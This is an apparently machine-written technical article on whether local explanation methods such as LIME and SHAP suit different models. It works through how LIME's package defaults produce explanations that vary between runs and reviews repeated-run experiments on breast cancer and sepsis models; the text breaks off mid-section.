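# Why local explanation methods do not suit every model, and why LIME's default settings give explanations that do not repeat

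## What a local explanation is, and what it means for one to be suitable and reproducible

A local explanation describes why a machine-learning model gave its output for one input, such as a patient, a loan application or a photograph. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole dataset. Most local explanations are attributions, which give each feature, word or image region a score intended to show how much it contributed to the prediction. Two of the most popular methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for inputs near the one being explained, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which averages the difference a feature makes over many combinations of the other features.

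In *Interpretable AI for bio-medical applications*, Sathyan, Weinberg and Cohen (2022) trained a neural network to classify breast masses as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. It classified 97% of the test cases correctly. LIME's explanation for one mass that the network classified as malignant gave the highest scores to worst texture (0.28), worst concave points (0.22) and worst smoothness (0.18), where "worst" means the average of the three largest readings. Fractal dimension and a few other measurements counted towards benign, but less strongly.

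This list alone is not evidence that a second run of LIME would produce much the same one, or that the network relied on texture. A doctor might reasonably take the list as the network's reasons, but doing so assumes both.

### Four families of methods

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13 attribution methods for image classifiers into four families. For someone choosing a method, the main difference between the families is what each requires from the model.

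Gradient methods compute how fast the score for a class would change if each input value changed by a tiny amount. The simplest, saliency, uses the absolute value of that derivative as the attribution. These methods need a differentiable model, so they work on a neural network but not on a random forest, whose output changes in steps. In *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, Galinkin (2022) notes this requirement for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

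Class activation maps use the feature maps inside an image network, which are grids of numbers recording where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, a widely used version, weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive values. It therefore needs both gradients and spatial feature maps. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, describes the gradient-based versions as fast but sometimes coarse, and says that versions that mask parts of the image are possibly more faithful but need more computation.

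Attention methods need attention matrices, the tables of weights in a transformer that set how much each image patch or word draws on every other. Attention rollout combines these matrices layer by layer to trace how information reaches the output. A convolutional network has no attention matrices, so the method cannot run on one. Even in a transformer, the weights do not describe all of the information flow, because information also travels through connections that bypass attention.

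Perturbation methods alter the input and record how the output changes. Occlusion, for instance, slides a grey patch across an image and maps the drop in the class probability at each position. LIME and the general-purpose versions of SHAP are also perturbation methods. These methods require only the ability to query the model.

### What "model-agnostic" promises

Perturbation methods need so little that their users call them model-agnostic. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, a checklist for describing explanation methods, Sokol and Flach (2020) treat this as portability, distinguishing model-agnostic methods, which work with any model family, from those that work with only one family or one type of model. I think they are right to list fidelity separately, under usability.

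To suit a model, an explanation method must run on that model and return scores that reflect what the model uses. A method can run without error and still return misleading scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present, and 0 when both or neither are. A straight-line fit that counts the four cases equally gives both features a score of zero, although the model uses nothing else, because a straight line cannot represent this rule. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) name an overly simple surrogate (the simple model that LIME fits) as one cause of poor fidelity.

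### Five questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "stability" and "consistency" for several different properties. It helps to ask what changes between two explanations and what stays fixed.

| Question | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation repeat? | The explanation method's seed | Model, input, settings |
| Does it survive a small change of input? | The input, slightly | Model, method |
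| Is it faithful? | Nothing: the comparison is with the model's behaviour | Model, input, method |
| Do two methods agree? | The method | Model, input |
| Do two models get the same explanation? | The model | Training data, input, method |

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random draws. An explanation is reproducible if it stays the same when only the seed changes, which is close to the definition in *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021). SHAP explanations, like LIME's, can fail to reproduce. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit model that refuses a loan. One SHAP run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while a second ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The model and the application are the same in both runs, so the whole difference comes from the explanation method.

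An explanation method is robust if it gives similar explanations for slightly different inputs that the model treats alike. Where the model's behaviour changes sharply between nearby inputs, a good explanation should change too. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) recounts the objection that an early robustness measure assumed a model behaves similarly on any two nearby inputs. A method can also be perfectly reproducible without being robust. Saliency involves no random draws, so it repeats exactly on the same input, but the gradient it reports can fluctuate a lot between neighbouring points.

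An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model uses. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes measures of false negatives from measures of false positives. For the breast mass, LIME would give a false negative if it missed a measurement that the network relied on, and a false positive if it gave texture a high score when the network ignored texture. Local fidelity is a narrower measure of how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's on samples near the input. Two surrogates with different weights can match about equally well.

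Two explanation methods can agree, or share an error, because they share their mathematics, so their agreement does not prove that either is faithful to the model. Sathyan and colleagues argue that similar results from LIME and SHAP justify higher confidence because the two tools work independently. That seems too generous, since Kernel SHAP, a common general-purpose version of SHAP, builds on LIME's linear fit, as Galinkin explains. He also reports a proof that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME for continuous data give the same explanation in expectation if both use the same Gaussian noise.

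The last question concerns the model. If two models make the same prediction in different ways, faithful explanations of them should differ, so a difference need not be a mistake. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives the example of a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk. Prior convictions rank first in the explanation of the tree-based model, at 38%, while age ranks first in that of the logistic regression, at 42%. Across 24 datasets, models that made identical predictions got substantially different attributions in more than a third of comparisons.

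Retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed can also change its explanations. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned 200 text models with different training seeds and explained them with a deterministic method, so any variation must come from the models. Whether the training seed or the explanation method's seed matters more seems to depend on the case. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that, for models of students in online courses, changing the training seed moved the feature scores far more than changing the explanation method's seed. Hwang and colleagues found that training generally contributed more disagreement on smaller datasets, while SHAP's own randomness contributed more on larger ones.

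### Why repeating is not enough

A method that named radius as the top feature for every mass and every model, without using any information about either, would be perfectly reproducible and robust, but useless. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that a constant explanation trivially satisfies many stability requirements, and therefore adds a faithfulness condition to rule such explanations out.

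*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that this tension can also arise in less trivial cases. Suppose two features carry the same information, and each trained model is equally likely to rely more on the first or the second. A ranking that stays the same across all those models can match their attributions for that pair at most half the time. This result concerns differences between trained models, so it does not justify a method that gives different explanations of one fixed model when only the method's seed changes.

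### Measuring overlap, order and faithfulness

For lists of top features, the usual measure is the Jaccard index, which Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, applied to repeated LIME explanations. It divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two lists of five features that share four contain six different features between them, so the Jaccard index is 4/6 = 0.67. If they share three, it is 3/7 = 0.43. Replacing one feature in five therefore lowers the index from 1 to 0.67, while the fraction of features shared falls only to 0.8. The two loan explanations above share no features, so their index is 0. Some papers instead report the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the index.

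How to interpret these values depends on the number of available features. Two random lists of five share 0.83 features on average (25/30) when drawn from 30 features, and about three when drawn from eight. An index of 0.43 is therefore well above chance for the breast-mass data and roughly at chance for a model with eight inputs.

The Jaccard index ignores order: the same five features in reverse still score 1. Rank correlation fills that gap. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

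$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. With five features, swapping the top two gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the top feature drops to last place and the others each move up one, the correlation is 0, and a complete reversal gives −1. Swapping the bottom two features also gives 0.9, though, and most readers would care much less about that swap.

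For more than two runs, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages the correlation over all pairs of runs (45 pairs for ten runs). Nishankar and colleagues used the same coefficient to check whether a ranking of explanation methods carries over from one image network to another. They ranked the methods by how often the highest-scored pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between eight networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is fairly direct evidence against choosing a method for one network because it did well on another.

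The deletion test is meant to measure faithfulness, which overlap and rank correlation between runs do not measure. It removes the highest-scored parts of an input first and measures how fast the model's output falls. In an invented example, a network gives a mass a 0.90 probability of being malignant. Replacing the three top-scored measurements with their averages, one after another, lowers the probability to 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20. Using a second explanation's order lowers it only to 0.88, 0.85 and 0.60. The first explanation does better because the mean probability after deletion is 0.38, compared with 0.78 for the second. The method that always names radius would do badly on any network that ignores radius, because deleting it would not change the output.

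The replacement step weakens the test because it can produce a mass that may not exist, such as one with an average radius and a very large perimeter, and the network's response to such a mass is poor evidence about real ones. Nishankar and colleagues attribute conflicting results in the literature partly to inconsistent choices of replacement values and masking thresholds. The test also somewhat favours methods like occlusion, which compute their scores from much the same drop in output that the test measures.

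## How LIME builds an explanation, and what its default settings leave to chance

To explain a prediction, LIME makes thousands of randomly altered copies of the input, known as perturbation samples, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the scores in the explanation. Because the copies are random, the coefficients vary from run to run.

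Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input $x$ as the surrogate $g$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$L(g)+\Omega(g)$$

The candidates for $g$ come from a chosen family of simple models, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated ones. The loss $L(g)$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the model $f$ near $x$:

$$L(g)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

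Each sample has two forms. The model receives $z$, an ordinary input, while the surrogate receives $z'$, a row of ones and zeros recording which parts of the original input are present in the sample. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as the distance $D$ from the original input grows, at a rate set by the kernel width $\sigma$. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set $\Omega$ to infinity if $g$ uses more than $K$ features and to zero otherwise, so it only limits how many features the explanation can use.

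LIME's own Python package sets how the samples are drawn and the value of $\sigma$, both of which these formulas leave open. Its newest version is 0.2.0.1, from June 2020, according to the release list on piwheels' *lime* page. LIME's documentation lists the default settings, and the source code shows what they do. Hugging Face's *lime tabular* is a copy of the code for tables, and uithub has a copy of most of the rest. The copies may not all match one release, since the documentation lists a choice of sampling method that the Hugging Face copy lacks, but they agree on the defaults below.

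### One table row, step by step

A network might take 30 measurements of a breast mass and output the probability that the mass is malignant. With its default settings, the LIME package explains that output as follows.

1. It cuts each column of the training data at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which gives four quartile bins per measurement. For each bin it stores the share of training rows inside it, their mean and their standard deviation.
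2. It creates 5,000 rows, of which the first is the unaltered mass. For every other row it draws a bin for each measurement, with probabilities equal to the training shares, so about a quarter each. It writes a 1 where the drawn bin is the one that the explained mass falls in, and a 0 elsewhere.
3. The network needs numbers, so the package turns each bin back into one. It draws a value from a normal distribution with the bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
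4. It queries the network on all 5,000 rows and keeps the probabilities.
5. It weights each row by its distance from the explained mass.
6. It selects ten measurements.
7. It fits a linear model to those ten columns of ones and zeros, and reports the coefficients in order of size.

Step 2 draws each column separately, so some samples describe masses that could not exist, as do some inputs in the deletion test. LIME uses these samples in the fit just as it uses the others.

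In step 5 the package measures Euclidean distance between rows of ones and zeros. The explained mass is a row of ones, so the squared distance is just $m$, the number of measurements that fell in a different bin. The weight is

$$\pi=\sqrt{\exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma^2}\right)},\qquad \sigma=0.75\sqrt{p}$$

where $p$ is the number of features. The paper's formula has no square root. Adding one has the same effect as multiplying the kernel width by $\sqrt2$, so the package's 0.75 corresponds to about 1.06 in the paper's version.

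Step 6 also differs from the paper. Ribeiro and colleagues chose features with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. The package offers the Lasso as an option, but its default setting, "auto", chooses a method based on how many features the user asks for. For more than six, it fits a regression to all the features and keeps those with the largest coefficients. For six or fewer, it starts with no features and repeatedly adds whichever one most improves the fit. A user who shortens the list from seven features to six therefore also changes the selection method, probably without knowing it.

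The final fit is a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. With 5,000 samples, the penalty has little effect. The package returns the coefficients along with R², a measure of local fidelity that gives the share of the weighted variation in the network's output that the linear model reproduces.

Under these defaults, a coefficient of 0.28 for worst texture would mean that the surrogate's output is 0.28 higher when worst texture is in the same quartile as the explained mass than when it is in any other quartile. The coefficient would not directly measure the effect of a small increase in texture.

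### Words and image regions

For text, the parts are words. The package first chooses at random how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. It then picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. In an example in the package's repository, a random forest gives a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME gives the words "Host" and "NNTP", which come from the message header, coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and in the example it does.

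For images, the parts are regions of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. The package hides each region with probability one half. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the hidden regions, but the package by default fills each one with its average colour. A patch of clear sky looks almost the same when hidden this way, so it will tend to get a coefficient near zero even if the model relies on it.

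For text and images, LIME uses cosine distance, which here equals $1-\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the fraction of parts kept. With the default widths, a text sample gets a weight of 0.98 if a tenth of its words are removed, 0.50 if half are removed, and 0.02 if nine tenths are removed. Image samples follow the same curve, but LIME hides each region by coin flip, so it rarely hides only a tenth of them. In an image with 50 regions, about 95% of samples have between 36% and 64% of the regions hidden, and their weights range from 0.73 down to 0.28.

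| Default | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| How a sample differs | New quartile bin for each feature, drawn from the training data | A random number of words deleted | Each region hidden with probability ½ |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine, times 100 | Cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of features) | 25 | 0.25 |
| Features kept | 10 | 10 | All regions |
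| Feature selection | "auto" | "auto" | "auto" |
| Seed | Unset | Unset | Unset |

### Which defaults create randomness

The random draws differ slightly between data types. For tables, LIME picks bins at random and then picks random numbers inside them. For text, it randomly chooses how many words to delete and which ones. For images, it randomly chooses which regions to hide. The package also draws a random seed for the algorithm that divides the image, so in principle the region boundaries can change between runs too.

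The effect of this randomness depends on the number of samples, because the random error in a coefficient shrinks with the square root of that number. Feature selection adds no randomness of its own, but it can make a tiny change in a coefficient visible, because a feature that drops from tenth place to eleventh disappears from the explanation.

If the user does not set a seed, every new session produces new samples. Even with a fixed seed, two consecutive explanations of the same mass come from different samples, because the package creates its random-number generator once, when the user sets up the explainer, and each explanation uses the next stretch of numbers. A patient's explanation therefore depends on how many patients the program explained before. The package's own tests get identical explanations only by building a new explainer with the same seed each time. Another test confirms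 that seeds 10 and 20 give different coefficients for the same newsgroup post.

Even when a fixed seed works as intended, it only makes LIME return the same explanation every time. The scores are no more accurate, and another seed can still give a different explanation.

The kernel width is the same in every run, so it cannot cause differences between runs, but its value is still arbitrary. Nothing about the network or the breast masses makes 0.75 a better choice than 0.5 or 2. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that any definition of the neighbourhood is arbitrary without prior information. The choices of four bins rather than ten, a limit of ten features and the colour of hidden regions are also arbitrary.

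Other implementations of LIME have different defaults. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the original package, sets the kernel width for tables to 25, while the original default for 30 features is 4.1. With a width of 25, even a sample that shares no bins with the explained input gets a weight of 0.98, so all samples are weighted almost equally. Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, draws 50 samples by default instead of 5,000. A paper that reports using "LIME with default settings" should therefore also name the package and version.

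### How local the fit is

The kernel is supposed to keep the fit local. For tables, the default kernel hardly does.

With quartile bins, a sample lands in a different bin from the explained input on about three quarters of its features, so a typical sample has $m = 0.75p$. Putting this into the package's formula gives

$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{0.75p}{2\times0.5625\,p}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)\approx0.51$$

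The number of features cancels out, so the typical weight is 0.51 whether a table has five columns or five hundred. (Without the square root, it would be 0.26.) A sample that shares no bins with the input still gets a weight of 0.41.

A weight of 0.51 is a problem because almost no other samples have weights near 1. With 30 features, about 95% of samples have weights between 0.45 and 0.59. Only about 14 of the 5,000 samples can be expected to share at least half their bins with the explained mass, and together they carry well under 1% of the total weight.

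The kernel's small effect can be calculated exactly. Each sample's weight is a product with one factor per feature, which is 1 if the feature matches and $e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$ if it does not. On average, weighting the samples therefore has the same effect as leaving them unweighted and drawing matching bins slightly more often. The chance that a feature matches rises from 25% to 25.6% with 30 features, and to 29.4% with four. The surrogate is thus close to an unweighted fit over the whole range of the training data.

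Only the coding remains local, since a 1 means "in the same quartile as this mass". Of the 5,000 rows sent to the network, one is the unaltered mass, and the other 4,999 come from the same distribution whichever mass the user asks about. Two masses that fall in the same quartile on all 30 measurements would therefore get the same explanation, apart from chance and the effect of the unaltered row, however differently the network treats them.

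This can make an explanation wrong as well as vague. Suppose a top-quartile texture raises the network's output by 0.40, but only for masses whose radius is also in the top quartile. For a mass with a high texture and a very small radius, changing the texture would not change the prediction. But about a quarter of the samples have a top-quartile radius, so LIME gives texture a coefficient of about 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. This is a false positive for that mass, although it fairly describes texture's average effect across masses. Drawing more samples would not correct the error, because LIME would only return 0.10 more consistently.

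The `sample_around_instance` option has no effect under LIME's default settings. According to the documentation, it centres the samples on the explained input instead of on the training mean. But binning is on by default, and the code then draws bins according to their shares of the training data and never reaches the lines that use the option. The package's contributor guide lists better ways to sample around a table row, and better alternatives to binning, as work still to be done.

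Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the weights reduce the influence of distant samples. The text kernel does this, at least for samples that have lost most of their words, but the default for tables weights near and distant samples almost equally. Down-weighting distant samples protects the fit from irrelevant behaviour far away, but does not by itself make the coefficients repeatable. If most samples count for little, the fit rests on fewer of them and the coefficients become noisier.

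### When two features swap places

How much the coefficients vary between runs depends mainly on how much of the network's output the surrogate leaves unexplained. If $s$ is the typical size of that leftover, $n$ the number of samples and $q$ the fraction of samples in which the feature matches, then the standard error of a coefficient (its typical random deviation from one run to the next) is roughly

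$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{n\,q(1-q)}}$$

With 5,000 samples and $q = 0.25$, the denominator is about 31. A leftover of 0.15 on the probability scale gives a standard error of about 0.005.

Part of the surrogate's error arises because a linear model cannot fully match the network. Another part arises because LIME turns bins back into numbers. The surrogate receives only ones and zeros, but the network receives the values drawn from the bins, so two samples with identical rows of ones and zeros can get different outputs. Even a feature marked 1 can vary, because its value is drawn from the same quartile as the explained mass's value instead of being set to that value.

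Suppose the network has a sharp threshold in the middle of one quartile of worst texture, so that half the values drawn from that quartile give an output 0.3 above the quartile's average and half give an output 0.3 below it. A quarter of the samples fall in that quartile, so the average squared residual is 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225, and its square root is 0.15. This threshold alone gives the coefficients of all the other measurements a standard error of 0.005, even if nothing else about the network adds to the residuals.

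Suppose two features would have coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09 with unlimited samples, and that their estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.005. The difference between the coefficients is 0.01, and its standard error is $0.005\sqrt2\approx0.0071$, so the gap is 1.41 standard errors wide. If the errors are normally distributed, the weaker feature gets the larger coefficient in about 8% of runs.

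Two runs rank the features differently when exactly one of them reverses the order, which happens with probability 2 × 0.079 × 0.921, or about 14.5%. Two analysts who explain the same prediction with the same settings would therefore get different rankings of these features about one time in seven, even if neither made a mistake.

Quadrupling the samples to 20,000 halves both standard errors. The gap becomes 2.83 standard errors wide, and the chance of disagreement drops to about 0.5%, but LIME has to query the model four times as often. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, so the extra time hardly matters for a model like that. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took them about ten minutes. Cutting the samples to 50 with everything else unchanged would make each standard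 error ten times larger, and two runs would disagree 49% of the time.

Smaller gaps take many more samples to resolve. Coefficients tend to bunch together lower down the list, where it gets cut off. If the tenth and eleventh features have true coefficients of 0.020 and 0.018, with the same standard errors of 0.005, two runs disagree about which belongs in the top ten nearly half the time. Lists that differ by that one feature have a Jaccard index of 9/11, or 0.82. Reducing the disagreement to 5% would take about 47 times as many samples, or well over 200,000 queries for one explanation. If the two coefficients are really equal, no number of samples will settle their order, and the best explanation would show a tie, which a ranked list cannot do.

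These figures are based on an assumed standard error, so real models may do better or worse. Experiments that rerun LIME on trained medical models show how large the differences are in practice.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, distinguish three sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations. The first is sampling variance, the run-to-run variation in explaining a single input. The second is sensitivity to settings, in particular the number of samples and how far from the input they spread. The third is variation in how credible the explanations look across different inputs to the same model.

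Zhang and colleagues studied the effects of chance and settings on artificial data, where they knew which features determined the label. Each data point had eight features. A decision tree used the first three to split the points into six groups, and within each group three features determined the label. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest and a gradient-boosting model (another ensemble of trees) on these data, then ran LIME 100 times on one point from each group and recorded the three features it selected each time.

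LIME's selections varied between runs. It also tended to select the features that the tree used for its splits, which matter across the whole dataset, over those that mattered in the point's own group. In the random forest experiment, the splitting features dominated for three of the six groups. When the researchers shrank the spread of the samples to a tenth for one of those groups, LIME recovered the three locally important features. The same change helped with the gradient-boosting model, though one of the splitting features still appeared.

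This is good evidence that a wide neighbourhood hides local behaviour, as the arithmetic for the default kernel also suggests. Zhang and colleagues describe LIME's default as drawing samples from a normal distribution near the explained point, with the training data's variance. The standard package samples this way only when binning is off and `sample_around_instance` is on, and it has no setting for their remedy, which is to shrink the spread to a tenth. The paper's description of the data also appears to contain an error. With inputs between 0 and 1 and coefficients of 1, the printed labelling rule would put every point in the same class, so the actual inputs or threshold must have been different.

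The researchers used text to study variation between inputs. A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up evidence word by word, distinguished newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in all 100 runs for one post, but for another it selected words with no evident connection to either topic.

It seems wrong to count this as uncertainty in LIME without further evidence, because the classifier may really have relied on those words. Whether the words look sensible to a reader is a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier. In the same collection of posts, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a classifier with 94% accuracy appeared to separate Christianity from atheism partly by the word "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. The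 odd-looking explanation was useful because it exposed this flaw in the data.

Zhang and colleagues' last experiment has the opposite problem. It concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The researchers had no access to the tool, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk labels and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants rated high-risk. The same five features came up consistently for both: juvenile felony count, prior convictions, days in jail, race and age. The researchers considered these explanations trustworthy because they varied little between runs and agreed between the two defendants.

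We would expect both facts if the five coefficients were so much larger than the rest that chance could not reorder the list. But a fit that mostly averages over the whole training set would also give two defendants similar explanations, even if the forest treated them differently. The agreement across 50 runs therefore doesn't show whether race mattered to the forest's output for either defendant, let alone to COMPAS itself.

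## Repeated LIME runs on breast cancer and sepsis models

Zhou and colleagues ran LIME many times on models trained on medical data to see how often its explanations repeat. They began with the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which contain 30 measurements for each of 569 masses. A random forest of 500 trees, trained on 80% of the masses, classified about 95% of the rest correctly.

They picked one of the remaining masses at random and explained the forest's prediction for it 100 times. Each run drew 1,000 perturbation samples and used the lasso to select five features. Only three features came up consistently, and their order changed between runs. The other two varied from run to run.

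### What the averages mean

Zhou and colleagues then compared all 190 pairs among 20 runs. They calculated the average Jaccard index for the top feature, the top two, and so on up to the top five. The averages were 0.61, 1.0, 1.0, 0.66 and 0.59.

With one feature per list, the index is 1 if two runs agree and 0 if they do not, so 61% of pairs agreed on the top feature. Every run had the same top two features, so one of those two always came first. The result fits 15 runs that put one of them first and 5 that put the other first. The 15 runs make 105 agreeing pairs and the 5 runs make 10, which together are 61% of the 190 pairs. With that split, a single LIME run would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of giving the less common order.

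The 0.66 for the top four reflects much more disagreement than the 0.61, even though it is slightly higher. Since the top three features never changed, any two lists of four share at least three features, and their index is at least 3/5 = 0.60. An average of 0.66 therefore means only about 15% of pairs agreed on the fourth feature. Across 20 runs, agreement that low requires at least five different features in fourth place. For the top five, an average of 0.59 means two runs shared 3.6 to 3.7 features on average.

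The LIME package's default of 5,000 samples would give somewhat more repeatable explanations, because the random error in each coefficient would be about 2.2 times smaller than with 1,000. If the top two features swap places in a quarter of runs with 1,000 samples, they should swap in about 7% of runs with 5,000, and the average index for the top feature would rise from 0.61 to about 0.88. These estimates are rough because 20 runs are too few to measure the original swap rate precisely.

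### Near-ties, and what the lasso adds

Zhou and colleagues also ran LIME on a formula, where the effect of each input can be calculated:

$$f(x)=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.05)^2+5.2x_4+5x_5$$

At the point being explained, (0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the slope is 18 for $x_3$, about 11 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, 5.2 for $x_4$ and 5 for $x_5$. The paper's expected order puts $x_1$ before $x_2$, but the derivative at this point is slightly larger for $x_2$. The average indices over 20 runs were 1.0, 0.82, 1.0, 0.79 and 1.0, again with 1,000 samples.

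The runs disagree only where the slopes are close. The 0.82 is consistent with 17 runs ranking one feature second and 3 ranking another second. The 0.79 is consistent with a split of 10 to 10, or 11 to 9, over fourth place, so LIME chose almost at random between inputs with slopes of 5.2 and 5. This would matter little to a reader who knew the slopes, because the two inputs have almost the same effect.

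The lasso makes near-ties harder to resolve. To show this without LIME, Zhou and colleagues generated data from the equation $y = x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, with three independent, normally distributed inputs and no noise. They drew 1,000 rows and recorded the order in which the lasso added the variables. In about 20% of runs, it wrongly added $x_3$ before $x_2$.

An ordinary least-squares fit would not make this mistake, because without noise it recovers the coefficients 1, 0.75 and 0.7 exactly from any such sample. The lasso adds variables one at a time, each time adding the one most strongly correlated with the part of $y$ not yet explained. When it selects between $x_2$ and $x_3$, it has only partly fitted $x_1$, so most of the effect of $x_1$ is still in the unexplained part. In 1,000 random rows, independent variables typically have chance correlations of about 0.03. These can change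 which variable is added, because the true gap between the two coefficients is only 0.05.

This is another reason not to read the breast cancer results as a test of LIME's defaults. For a list of five features, the package by default refits the model after adding each feature instead of using the lasso. Refitting removes more of the earlier features' influence before the next choice.

### The same data with other models

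Zhou and colleagues repeated the breast cancer test with two other models. One was a support vector machine, which classifies a mass by comparing it with certain training examples. The other was a neural network with two hidden layers of 12 and 8 units. Both classified over 90% of the test masses correctly. They again used 1,000 samples, and each average covers 20 runs on one randomly selected mass.

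For the neural network, the averages were 0.73, 0.87, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.55, broadly similar to those for the forest. Differences this small mean little, particularly as the two models may not have been explained on the same mass. For the support vector machine, the averages were 1, 0.35, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.18. LIME put the same feature first in every run, but the rest of the explanation varied widely.

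If LIME always put the same feature first and drew the other four at random from the remaining 29, the expected averages would be 1, 0.36, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.19, almost exactly what Zhou and colleagues measured. In this experiment, then, LIME's explanation of the support vector machine contained one repeatable feature and four that were indistinguishable from random picks. A reader could not have discovered this from a single explanation, because LIME gives all five features a score in the same format.

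The model may be part of the reason. This support vector machine used a kernel based on the distance between masses. Unless someone rescales the inputs first, measurements with large numerical values, such as area, account for nearly all of that distance. The other measurements would then have coefficients close to zero, and their order would depend on chance. These measurements cannot all have been exactly tied, however, because S-LIME, Zhou and colleagues' repaired version of LIME, selected features much more consistently when it could draw up to 100,000 samples.

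If this is what happened, the unstable part of the explanation is fairly harmless, because it means the model hardly used those four features. A user could discover this from the size of the coefficients and how much they vary between runs. The list of feature names would instead suggest that all five mattered.

### A sepsis model with 600 inputs

The second medical task was predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from intensive care records. Zhou and colleagues used data on 15,309 patients from the MIMIC-III database, of whom 1,221 developed sepsis. For each patient, the model received 25 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, age and sex, at each of 24 hourly time steps.

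The model was a recurrent neural network, which reads the hours in order and carries information forward from one to the next. Its AUC on the test patients was about 0.75, meaning it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it about 75% of the time. Zhou and colleagues did not try to tune it further.

LIME's table explainer requires one row per case, so it joins the 24 hours into a single row of 600 separate features. It treats temperature at hour 23 and temperature at hour 24 as unrelated. The table below lists the average Jaccard indices for this model and the breast cancer models, all with 1,000 samples and 20 runs per case.

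| Explained model and cases | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest, one mass | 0.61 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Breast cancer, random forest, mean of 50 masses | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Breast cancer, support vector machine, one mass | 1 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Breast cancer, neural network, one mass | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
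| Sepsis, recurrent network, first patient | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Sepsis, recurrent network, second patient | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Sepsis, recurrent network, mean of 50 patients | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

For the first sepsis patient, pairs of runs agreed on the most important feature only 37% of the time. Their top five lists had an average overlap index of 0.26, or about two shared features. The second patient's explanations were even less reproducible.

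For both tasks, runs agreed more on average over 50 cases than in the individual examples. For breast cancer, 90% of pairs agreed on the top feature, so the mass with 0.61 was an unusually bad example in that respect. The average of 0.80 for the top five could mean, for instance, that 40% of pairs had identical lists and the other 60% differed by one feature. There is no such average for the support vector machine and the neural network, so their results could also be unrepresentative. For sepsis, agreement is poor even on average, with barely half of pairs agreeing on the top feature.

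### Why 1,000 samples are too few for 600 features

When LIME selects features from 600 columns, it has to distinguish real effects from chance correlations. In 1,000 samples, a column that has no effect on the model's output will still typically correlate with it by about 0.03, positively or negatively. The largest of 600 such correlations will usually be around 0.10.

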